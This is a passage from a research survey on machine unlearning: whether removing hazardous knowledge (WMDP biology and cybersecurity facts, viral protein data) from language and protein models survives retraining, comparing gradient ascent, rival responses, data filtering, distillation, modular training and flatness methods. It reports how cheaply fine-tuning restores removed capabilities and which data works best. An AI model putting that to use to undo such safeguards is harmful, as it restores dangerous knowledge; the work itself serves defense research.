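| Task vector | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; not reached in 17% of runs |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | Not reached | Not reached |

The weights explain the difference. Kodama and colleagues measured how far the pattern for the removed clause had turned from its original direction, on a scale where 0 means an identical pattern and 1 means an unrelated one. After gradient ascent the distance was at most 0.002, so the pattern had hardly changed even though the clause no longer appeared in the network's output. After distillation the distance was about 1.

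Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why practice on other clauses brings back the missing one. Removal might be so shallow that any random disturbance undoes it, or retraining might push the weights back along the path they took during removal. The researchers split each change made by retraining into a part along the line of the removal and a part at right angles to it. After removal by task vector, the part along the line averaged between 91% and 100% of the size of the whole change, and gradient ascent gave similar results. For a clause with four inputs, a change in a random direction would average only about 42%. Retraining was therefore reversing the removal rather than just disturbing the weights at random.

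Kodama and colleagues didn't test training a rival response, and their networks would be poorly suited to it because they can answer only yes or no. In such a network, suppressing "yes" and training "no" shift the output in the same direction and differ only in strength. An experiment needs at least three possible answers to distinguish the two methods.

### Why the strongest components recover first

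Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical reason to expect this reversal in large models.

When a language model reads a token, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. Xiao and colleagues collected these lists from Llama 3.1 8B as it read the forget set, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the lists varied, ordered from most variation to least. The first few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for the vast majority of the variation. They mostly capture features that many texts share, while the many minor components hold more of what is specific to one text.

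Their first theorem concerns where removal does its work. If *σ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is the amount of variation along direction *k*, the average squared change that removal makes in that direction is proportional to *σ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, apart from a small noise term. Most of the change therefore lands in the dominant components. The second theorem gives the fraction of that change that retraining reverses after *T* steps:

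Recovery<sub>*k*</sub> ≈ 1 − *e*<sup>−*c σ<sub>k</sub>*² *T*</sup>

where *c* is a positive constant. Each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and that fraction is larger where there is more variation. Suppose retraining has gone on just long enough to reverse 90% of the change in the strongest direction. The formula then gives these figures for weaker ones:

| Variation compared with the strongest direction | Reversed by then | Reversed after ten times as much retraining |
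|---|---|---|
| The same | 90% | Practically all |
| A tenth | 21% | 90% |
| A hundredth | 2% | 21% |

Ordinary removal mostly changes a model's dominant components, where retraining undoes the changes fastest. In Llama, after gradient ascent, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant components but much less of the change in the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues report the same pattern with other removal losses.

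Xiao and colleagues simplify their theorems by treating the model's behaviour as changing in proportion to changes in its weights, which is reasonable for small changes but less so for the large ones that gradient ascent can cause. They also assume that the retraining data have the same dominant directions as the forget set. This fits retraining on related material. Ordinary web pages probably share some of those directions, such as the ones for grammar, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

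The recovery formula has no term for the removal loss, so how fast a change in a given direction comes undone doesn't depend on whether the developer was suppressing "Biscuit" or training "Pepper" as a rival response. This is the best theoretical support for treating the two methods alike, but it doesn't prove that they are equally fragile, because the method could affect which directions change. The main experiments cover gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that disturb internal signals, but no rival response.

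### Is hiding inevitable?

If removal comes undone because it changes things that many facts share, removal that leaves those things unchanged should last longer. Sondej and Yang based their 2025 method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), on this idea.

They illustrate the problem with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can become less likely to write "Paris" by forgetting this one fact, but also by forgetting what "capital" means or that an answer should follow "is". By their measure, an update that removes the fact about Paris disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining the model on almost any facts of that form repairs the shared mechanisms, which also restores the fact about Paris.

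Sondej and Yang noticed that they could predict how well a removal would last from the damage it did elsewhere. When they retrained a model on other facts, it usually regained what it had lost after its error on the retain set rose by 0.1%, but not what it had lost before then. If this holds in general, rival responses may have an advantage separate from filling a gap. Rival-response training converges and gradient ascent doesn't, so a careful developer might find it easier to stay below the threshold with a rival response. But training a rival response can also disturb parts of the model that other abilities rely on, and Sondej and Yang didn't test this method.

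CIR filters each update before applying it. The change to a layer's weights is a product of two lists of numbers, the activations coming into the layer and the gradients coming back from the output. CIR first finds what is common to many texts in each list, namely the average and the strongest principal components. If *a* is an incoming activation, *m* the direction of the average and *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on the strongest components, all of length one, it calculates

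*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *m*) *m*

*a*″ = *a*′ − (*a*′ · *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>1</sub> − (*a*′ · *p*<sub>2</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub> − …

and uses *a*″ in place of *a*. Sondej and Yang subtracted 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. What is left should be specific to the fact they want to remove. They combined this with a loss called MLP breaking, which trains certain layers so that their output on hazardous text no longer resembles what it used to be.

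Following Deeb and Roger, they tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B by removing a set of WMDP facts, retraining the model on 80% of them and measuring its accuracy on the rest. After retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy on biology 80 times as much as the best competing method, and on cybersecurity 30 times as much. These ratios make the difference look larger than it is, because none of the competing methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under the same strict limit on side effects.

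Xiao and colleagues tested CIR themselves and added a step called minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the representations before calculating the loss. The original model scored 58% on cybersecurity and 64% on biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity after removal | Cybersecurity after retraining | Biology after removal | Biology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
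| RMU | 29% | 55% | 27% | 50% |
| MLP breaking | 27% | 56% | 30% | 59% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20% | 37% | 22% | 30% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 26% | 32% | 23% | 26% |

With both additions, the biology score after retraining is about chance level, and the model's MMLU score falls by less than a point. As a check, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of middling or random components instead of the dominant ones. Retraining then brought the cybersecurity score back to 37% or 38%, compared with 32% when the dominant components were subtracted, so it matters which components the method spares.

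Even the remaining rise in accuracy may not come entirely from hidden knowledge. In Sondej and Yang's cybersecurity set, the correct option was the longest of the four in 52% of the questions where retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others. Retraining may partly have taught the model to favour long options.

These results are strong evidence against the stronger form of the second view, that fine-tuning can only hide what a model knows. Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks are also evidence against it, though distillation is close to keeping the knowledge out from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering training data. The weaker form, that the common methods mostly hide knowledge, seems right for suppression.

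CIR has so far been tested on easier removals than a real one would be. Sondej and Yang used 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions, and they say that protecting against real misuse would mean removing many times more facts. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial prompts could still draw the answers out. Sondej and Yang say that CIR works with any removal loss, which ought to include training the model to answer "Pepper". Testing CIR with both gradient ascent and a rival response would show whether the choice between them still matters once the shared machinery is protected.

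## The case for keeping the knowledge out from the start

The third view holds that CIR and the other removal methods act too late, because they start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A trace can come back only if training formed it, so a developer who wants the knowledge to stay absent should change the training data or control where in the network the knowledge ends up. In the dog example, the developer would delete the pages about the Hendersons before training began.

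### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to pick 6,178 technical terms from the scientific papers behind WMDP's biology questions. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8–9% of the total. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion they rechecked the flagged documents with a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. On test documents, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

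Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two versions that are harder to guess. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU |
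|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to chance, and they lost little general knowledge. But the unfiltered model didn't know much biology either, so the filters had only a modest amount to keep out. Anthropic's researchers got a smaller effect when they filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cut their model's lead over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*).

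*Deep Ignorance* mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after ordinary training. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weights so that hazardous text no longer produces the internal signals it used to, while harmless text still does. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained all the models on 24,453 hazardous papers, the collection used to write the benchmark's questions. Each run lasted about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of its run. The filtered models improved too, but O'Brien and colleagues found them still noticeably behind at the end. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

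In a more telling test, the models were given the same kind of training on harmless Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The model with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along, like the models that Doshi and Stickland retrained on web pages. The flat scores are good evidence that the filtered models had nothing comparable to recover.

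Retraining the filtered model on the hazardous papers raised its scores, so Stephen Casper, who led the study with O'Brien, went too far when he said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that 10,000 steps is not very many and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. In support of this, retraining on the web documents that their classifier rated most hazardous raised scores less than retraining on the same number of tokens from the expert-chosen papers.

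Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the abstracts together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can also read it without the model's help. This is reassuring about a single abstract, but less so about a model that can search hundreds of papers and explain them to a novice.

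Filtering also doesn't seem to work on every kind of behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on behaviour that depends on precise knowledge. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model trained on none of them can't state it, but a model can produce rude text without having seen any particular document.

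### A less durable result with proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in amino acids hidden during training. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already rely on filtering the training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

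*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests how long this protection lasts. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data.

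Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their loss on other proteins almost unchanged. In the largest model, the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins. Most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more capability to prevent there.

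Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. At their prices for computing time, this cost less than 15 cents for each of the two smallest models, about $1 for the model with 150 million weights, about $15 for the one with 650 million and $47–79 for the one with 3 billion. Even for the largest model, fine-tuning took less than half a per cent of the computation used to train it. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable", and notes that developers have cited it as a reason for releasing weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and adds that filtered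 models may already contain some dangerous signals.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. O'Brien and colleagues stopped after 305 million tokens, when the filtered models were still behind, and counted that as resistance. Maiwald and colleagues continued until the filtered models caught up, which took the larger ones about a billion tokens. A token in a protein model is a single amino acid, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but O'Brien's models might also have caught up by a billion. O'Brien's retraining was also inexpensive, at about $50 a run by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate, given a suitable set of papers.

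Protein models and language models probably differ most in how hard it is to find the data that would restore the missing knowledge. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, ready for training, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably ignore the effort of finding them. Someone who wanted to restore a language model's knowledge of weapons would have to find and select the right documents, and developers and governments could make some of those harder to get.

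How well filtering works may also depend on the kind of knowledge removed. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, so a protein model trained without them still learns much that applies to them. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the extra training, so a gap remained. Wikipedia articles produced no similar recovery in O'Brien's models, whose task required particular facts. General knowledge clearly helps more with proteins than with questions about individual experiments.

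Keeping the knowledge out from the start may work better in larger models. In the protein models, both the effect of filtering and the effort needed to undo it grew with the number of weights. Maiwald and colleagues think that effort could become a serious obstacle in much larger models, though they tested no model with more than 3 billion weights.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Filtering requires a developer to sort an enormous amount of text before training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead start from a finished model and try to discard its old weights through distillation, which Kodama and colleagues used on much smaller networks. A student model that starts from random weights can learn from its teacher only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

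The first experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the starting weights matter. They trained one model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The results were similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

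This result is a problem for the first view. Eldan and Russinovich could only estimate what a model that had never read Harry Potter would predict, whereas Lee and colleagues had the actual predictions of a model that had never learned Korean. No rival response could be closer to the ideal, yet the model trained on those predictions still relearned Korean much faster than a model learning it for the first time. The experiment shows that a perfect match in behaviour isn't enough to remove all trace of the old knowledge, though it doesn't show whether a rival response lasts longer than suppression.

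A developer normally has no model that was never taught the dangerous skill and could serve as a teacher for distillation. Lee and colleagues therefore applied an ordinary removal method, such as gradient difference, to a model and used the result as the teacher for a student network that started from random weights. The students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from a teacher that could still solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and had lost much of its ability to add and subtract.

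A student model will also copy traces that a test of the top answer would miss. If rival-response training leaves "Biscuit" at 3%, six times its probability in a model never taught the name, a student that matches the trained model closely will learn to give it 3% too. Distillation should work best after a removal that leaves the probabilities close to those of the never-taught model.

Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it, a method they call UNDO. The student's starting weights are

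*θ*<sub>student</sub> = (1 − *α*) *θ*<sub>altered</sub> + *α β N*

where *θ*<sub>altered</sub> stands for the weights after removal, *N* for random numbers and *β* for the size of the noise. With *α* at 0, the old weights stay as they are, and with *α* at 1, nothing of them is left. Higher values made the removal last longer but required more distillation to restore the model's other abilities. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as filtering did, for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs a decision about every document.

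Those results come from small models and artificially clean divisions, such as the one between English and Korean. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a model of about 2 billion weights, with *α* at 0.25. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by nearly 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A large developer could afford a longer repair, but it would cost a good part of a second training run.

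### A removable compartment for each topic

Filtering and distillation both withhold the knowledge from every user, including the virologists who need it. Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument" for this reason. With filtering, a company that wants one model for vetted laboratories and another for the public has to train both. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that produces several versions of a model from one training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

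GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to each layer for every sensitive topic. On ordinary text, training updates the general weights as usual. On a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, but the module does most of the learning. After training, the developer can delete the module or leave it in place for approved users. With four topics, each on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The developer would delete the modules before an open-weight release.

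Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting the module for a topic removed that topic about as well as filtering it out of the training data would have, with little effect on anything else. The results were similar in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the difference between having a topic and lacking it grew with model size.

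GRAM doesn't strictly keep the knowledge out of the general weights. In the 800-million-weight models, those weights also learned from about half the batches of sensitive text. Roland and colleagues chose this setting to help the retained topics. When they retrained the models, deletion still held up about as well as filtering, whereas retraining mostly reversed a removal method applied after training. But their retraining test used about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say the test represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

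GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appears when some of the dangerous text is unlabelled. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the data and tested how well the resulting models predicted the unwanted topics. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the GRAM model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. A filter lets unlabelled virology through, and every weight can learn from it. With GRAM, Roland and colleagues think the virology module absorbs much of the knowledge in the unlabelled papers because it has already specialised in the topic. No real filter finds everything, so this could matter a good deal in practice. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

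### Where developers still need removal

Filtering training data doesn't help with a model already trained on unfiltered data, unless its developer is willing to pay for most of another training run. For open-weight models, even a new run would leave the old copies in circulation.

Filtering and GRAM also require the developer to know in advance what is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from papers that experts had already marked as hazardous. If a laboratory technique that seemed harmless during training turns out a year later to help with making a weapon, knowledge of it will already be spread through the model's general weights. Distillation can handle this case because the developer can choose the target after training, but it needs an ordinary removal method to produce the teacher model.

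Anthropic acknowledges that certain dangerous capabilities could be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM would separate them cleanly. A model trained without papers on enhancing viruses, for example, could still work out part of their content from ordinary virology, which it would need to be useful to doctors.

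## Which method slows relearning more: the direct comparisons

A developer with a finished model has to choose between training in a rival response and using gradient ascent, but few experiments have tested both with the same retraining. In a fair comparison, both methods would start from the same model and target the same facts, make the old answers equally rare, and do equal damage to the model's other abilities. Both altered models would then get the same retraining. In the experiments so far, only some of these conditions are equal, and the others sometimes differ by enough to explain the result.

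### Wrong answers against ascent in a language model

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) has the closest comparison in a language model. Deeb and Roger removed facts from Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, with RMU, and with a form of rival-response training they call random incorrect answers, which teaches the model every wrong option of a multiple-choice question. For example, if a question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973, the model would train on sentences giving each year except 1975, the correct answer.

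They used four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

| Set | Contents | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, grouped so that the groups have little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
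| Random Birthdays | Invented people with randomly chosen years of birth | Fine-tuning, just before removal |

Deeb and Roger divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. After removing all five, they retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos took the throne, so retraining on some facts shouldn't teach the model the others. If it starts answering the held-back questions correctly, the answers were probably in the weights all along. The measure is

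Recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies taken on the held-back facts.

| Removal method | Recovery rate, facts from pretraining | Recovery rate, facts from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Above 88% | Below 35% |
| Random incorrect answers | Above 88% | Below 35% |
| RMU | Above 88% | Still high |

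A recovery rate never gets close to zero, because a model that only guesses still answers a quarter of four-option questions correctly. If the original model scores 60%, a guessing model would have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which keeps about four-fifths of the original model's lead over guessing. So these methods may have removed a little of the pretrained knowledge, but they left most of it.

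On pretrained facts, the test couldn't have detected a small advantage for either method. With an original score of 60%, recovery rates of 88% and 100% are only seven points of accuracy apart, and Deeb and Roger estimate their sampling error at up to 5.5 points. But the results rule out a large advantage. If wrong answers had made the old ones much harder to recover, the recovery rate would have been well below 88%.

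Each method was applied to the same model and the same facts, and each could lower accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. The retraining was also the same, with six learning rates, up to six passes through the data, and the best result counted. But within the 5% limit, training on wrong answers lowered accuracy on the pretrained facts less than gradient difference or RMU did, so the rival response was weaker even before retraining.

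One possible reason is that the model learned the wrong answers as plain statements but was tested with multiple-choice questions. Holmes's rats similarly showed more of the old fear after counterconditioning than after extinction when the setting changed. But gradient difference also used plain statements, and its effect carried over better. Deeb and Roger also tried applying both losses only to the year in each sentence, in case the other words were diluting the effect, and found no significant difference.

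### Why newly taught facts stayed away

The results for the birthdays were very different. Recovery rates were below 35% after both gradient ascent and training on wrong answers. If the original model answered nearly all of the birthday questions correctly, that means a score of at most about 35% after retraining. A Llama model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31% after the same retraining, so both methods left the model close to one that had never learned them.

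Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. A less reassuring possibility is that the birthdays were still in the model, each hidden separately. Retraining on some facts can reveal others only if the same change hides them all.

They tested this possibility on a model in which they knew the knowledge was hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they applied gradient difference to the second half alone, so the facts stored in the first half couldn't change. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some people's dates but not others'. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83%. Since retraining could recover facts hidden this selectively,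 real removal seems the better explanation for the main result, although hiding in an ordinary model might work differently.

I would be more confident of this with a second dataset.

An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result. Retraining recovered the facts, but a few names in that version appeared more than once with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered the facts.

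The difference between old and new knowledge matters when interpreting much of the other research. TOFU also relies on facts the model has only just learned through fine-tuning, so both methods may look more durable on it than they would against knowledge of virology. The list experiments in psychology have a similar bias, since most volunteers had learned the old answers in a single sitting. Deeb and Roger recommend testing removal on knowledge from pretraining, the usual source of a dangerous capability.

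### Random labels on photographs

The most favourable result for rival responses comes from image classifiers. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) used ResNet-50, a standard network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They made the network forget roughly 5% of its training pictures, retrained it on all of those pictures for one epoch, and measured how much its accuracy on them rose.

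One of their methods, NegGrad, is a form of gradient difference. Another, random labelling (RL), continues ordinary training on all the pictures but gives those in the forget set random labels, which change every epoch. A photograph of a trout might be labelled "bicycle" in one epoch and "tulip" in the next.

| Learning rate in retraining | Rise after ascent | Rise after random labels |
|---|---|---|
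| 0.002 | 8.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 0.003 | 11.2 points | 8.5 points |
| 0.004 | 12.8 points | 9.6 points |

These figures are averages over three forget sets, which differ in how strongly the network had memorised the pictures. A picture counts as strongly memorised if the network usually gets it right after training on it and usually gets it wrong without that training. A network never trained on the weakly memorised pictures would still recognise most of them, so high accuracy on those doesn't mean that removal failed.

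The two methods held the network, the pictures and the retraining equal, but their starting points were far apart:

| Accuracy before retraining | Ascent | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly memorised forget set | 13% | 9% |
| Moderately memorised forget set | 60% | 37% |
| Weakly memorised forget set | 98% | 89% |
| Average of the three forget sets | 57% | 45% |
| Average on the retain set | 92% | 79% |

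Random labels had removed more accuracy than ascent, so those networks had more to regain, but they regained less. At the lowest learning rate, the ascent networks recovered 20% of the distance to perfect accuracy and the random-label networks 13%. At the highest rate, they recovered 30% and 18%. The lower starting point therefore doesn't explain the smaller rise in any simple way.

The damage to the retain set is harder to dismiss. Random labels left the networks 13 points worse on pictures they were supposed to keep recognising. A network that has become worse at telling fish from flowers may be slower to relearn a particular picture of a trout, regardless of how much it had forgotten about that picture. A single epoch of gentle retraining also measures only the start of relearning, so the slower network might have caught up later.

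### Whether a random label acts as a rival

On the first view, a rival response lasts because the cue now triggers it instead of the original answer. Random labels make poor rivals because they change too often for the network to learn any one of them as the new answer. Over many epochs, training on them pushes the network to spread its probability evenly over the wrong answers.

In the three-answer example, this makes random labels almost the same as suppression. Suppose the developer trains equally on C and D until B, the old answer, has a probability of 1%. The logits of B, C and D end at −1.27, 2.63 and 2.63, the same values that gradient ascent produced. The two methods move the logits along the same path at different speeds, so retraining takes equally long after either one to make B the most likely answer again.

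With 100 possible answers, spreading probability evenly across the wrong ones protects less against relearning than concentrating it on a single rival. Suppose B has a probability of 0.1%. If the other 99 answers share the rest equally, each has about 1%, making it ten times as likely as B. If one rival has nearly all the probability, it is about a thousand times as likely as B. With the same step size as before, B becomes the most likely answer again after about 2,300 steps in the first case and 4,000 in the second. Ascent tends to concentrate probability on whichever wrong answer was already most likely, so by this reasoning it should often resist retraining better than random labels do.

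Tang and Khanna found the reverse, so competition between answers at the output can't explain the slower relearning. The more likely cause is the weights that many pictures share, which the example leaves out.

### Forgetting more, or moving further

The evidence is mixed on whether a method that removes more at first also lasts longer. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates at increasing strength, until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%. Even then, retraining restored most of the held-back dates. They often saw the same result with other methods when they dropped the retain set.

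Huang and colleagues ran a small relearning test on WMDP with Llama 2 7B. They compared gradient ascent and NPO with their own method, which reverses the effect of extra training on the forget set. The original model scored 5.21 on their measure, where a lower score means less hazardous knowledge.

| Method | After removal | After relearning | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.53 | 4.88 | 91% |
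| NPO | 0.98 | 5.01 | 95% |
| Reversed memorisation | 0.54 | 3.82 | 70% |

NPO lowered the score more than ascent did, but its score after relearning was slightly higher, so a lower score after removal didn't guarantee a lower one after relearning. Reversed memorisation had the lowest score both times. Its score rose by 3.28 points during relearning, almost the same as ascent's 3.35, so its advantage shows only in the smaller share regained and the lower final score.

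This method involves no rival response, so something else must explain why it held up better. Its final weights are

*θ*<sub>removed</sub> = *θ*<sub>original</sub> + *α* (*θ*<sub>original</sub> − *θ*<sub>memorised</sub>)

where *θ*<sub>memorised</sub> stands for the weights of the copy that had the extra training. Huang and colleagues normally set *α* to 4, which puts the altered model four times as far from the original as the copy is, in the opposite direction. They attribute the resistance to this exaggerated difference. Retraining does have further to go, but the test didn't vary the distance while holding the amount of forgetting constant, so it can't separate the two.

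Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues tested "I don't know" answers and the plausible wrong answers of Mekala and colleagues, but they left both out of the relearning test. Developers would be most likely to use these two rival responses. In one informal test, a Llama 3 model trained to say "I don't know" regained much less hazardous biology knowledge than an NPO model did after further training on school mathematics. However, it had also lost more general ability beforehand, so the same doubt applies as with random labels.

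### A flatter loss surface

Another possible explanation is that some removals leave the model on a flatter part of the loss surface, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. Where the surface is flat, a small change to the weights barely alters the loss. Retraining is a series of small changes, so a removal that leaves the model there should take longer to undo.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a removal method. They first showed that NPO is fragile without it. After they used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, one epoch of training on as few as 20 to 60 examples from the forget set could bring the harmful answers back.

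Their remedy treats the person who retrains the model as an opponent. Instead of minimising the forget loss at the current weights, *θ*, it minimises the worst value that the opponent could reach with a change *δ* no larger than *ρ*:

*L*<sub>flat</sub>(*θ*) = max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ*</sub> *L*<sub>forget</sub>(*θ* + *δ*) ≈ *L*<sub>forget</sub>(*θ*) + *ρ* ‖∇*L*<sub>forget</sub>(*θ*)‖

Here a low forget loss means successful removal. The last term is the steepness of the surface multiplied by the size of the change, so the method searches for weights where removal is successful and hard to disturb. This is sharpness-aware minimisation, which other researchers developed to help networks perform better on new data. Fan and colleagues report that it and several related smoothing techniques consistently made removal more resistant to relearning. The guarantee covers only small changes, but a determined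 person can keep training until the weights have changed by much more than *ρ*.

Tang and Khanna used a version of the same technique with both ascent and random labels, which makes it possible to compare its effect with the difference between the two. These are the rises in forget-set accuracy at the lowest learning rate:

| Original training | Removal method | Ordinary removal | Flatter removal |
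|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ascent | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary | Random labels | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Flatter | Ascent | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Flatter | Random labels | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Using the technique during removal slowed relearning in all four rows, though only by a tenth of a point in the first. That small benefit disappeared at the highest learning rate, where the rise was 13.0 points with the technique and 12.8 without. Using the technique during the original training made relearning faster throughout. Flatness therefore seems to help only if the removal produces it.

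It doesn't explain why random labels did better than ascent. With ordinary original training, the technique reduced ascent's rise by 0.1 points, while switching from ascent to random labels reduced it by 1.5 points. Tang and Khanna also designed Sharp MinMax, a method that makes the surface steep for the forget set while keeping it flat for the retain set. Its rise was 8.3 points, no worse than ordinary ascent's.

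The three-answer example also gives no reason to expect a single rival to leave the surface flatter. When B's probability is 1%, a small change of size *ρ* to the logits can raise the logarithm of that probability by up to 1.40*ρ* after training on C and by up to 1.21*ρ* after ascent, so the surface is slightly steeper after training on the rival.

Larger changes to the shared weights are still the most plausible reason for the random-label result, and the damage to the retain set supports this explanation. But it is incomplete, because adding the flatness technique to random labels slowed relearning further while raising average accuracy on the retain set from 79% to 81%, so some of the resistance came without extra damage. None of these experiments shows that the rival response itself caused the advantage.

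### False documents

Random labels and isolated wrong answers are crude rival responses. A set of false documents could give a model a complete alternative account of a subject, and Anthropic's alignment team reported a successful proof of concept in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues followed that work, hoping to make their filtered models even more resistant.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous biology papers in two ways. The weaker version swapped numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms for substitutes that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The stronger version kept each paper's subject but filled it with misused school biology terms, so that one passage describes the anthrax bacterium as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". They mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

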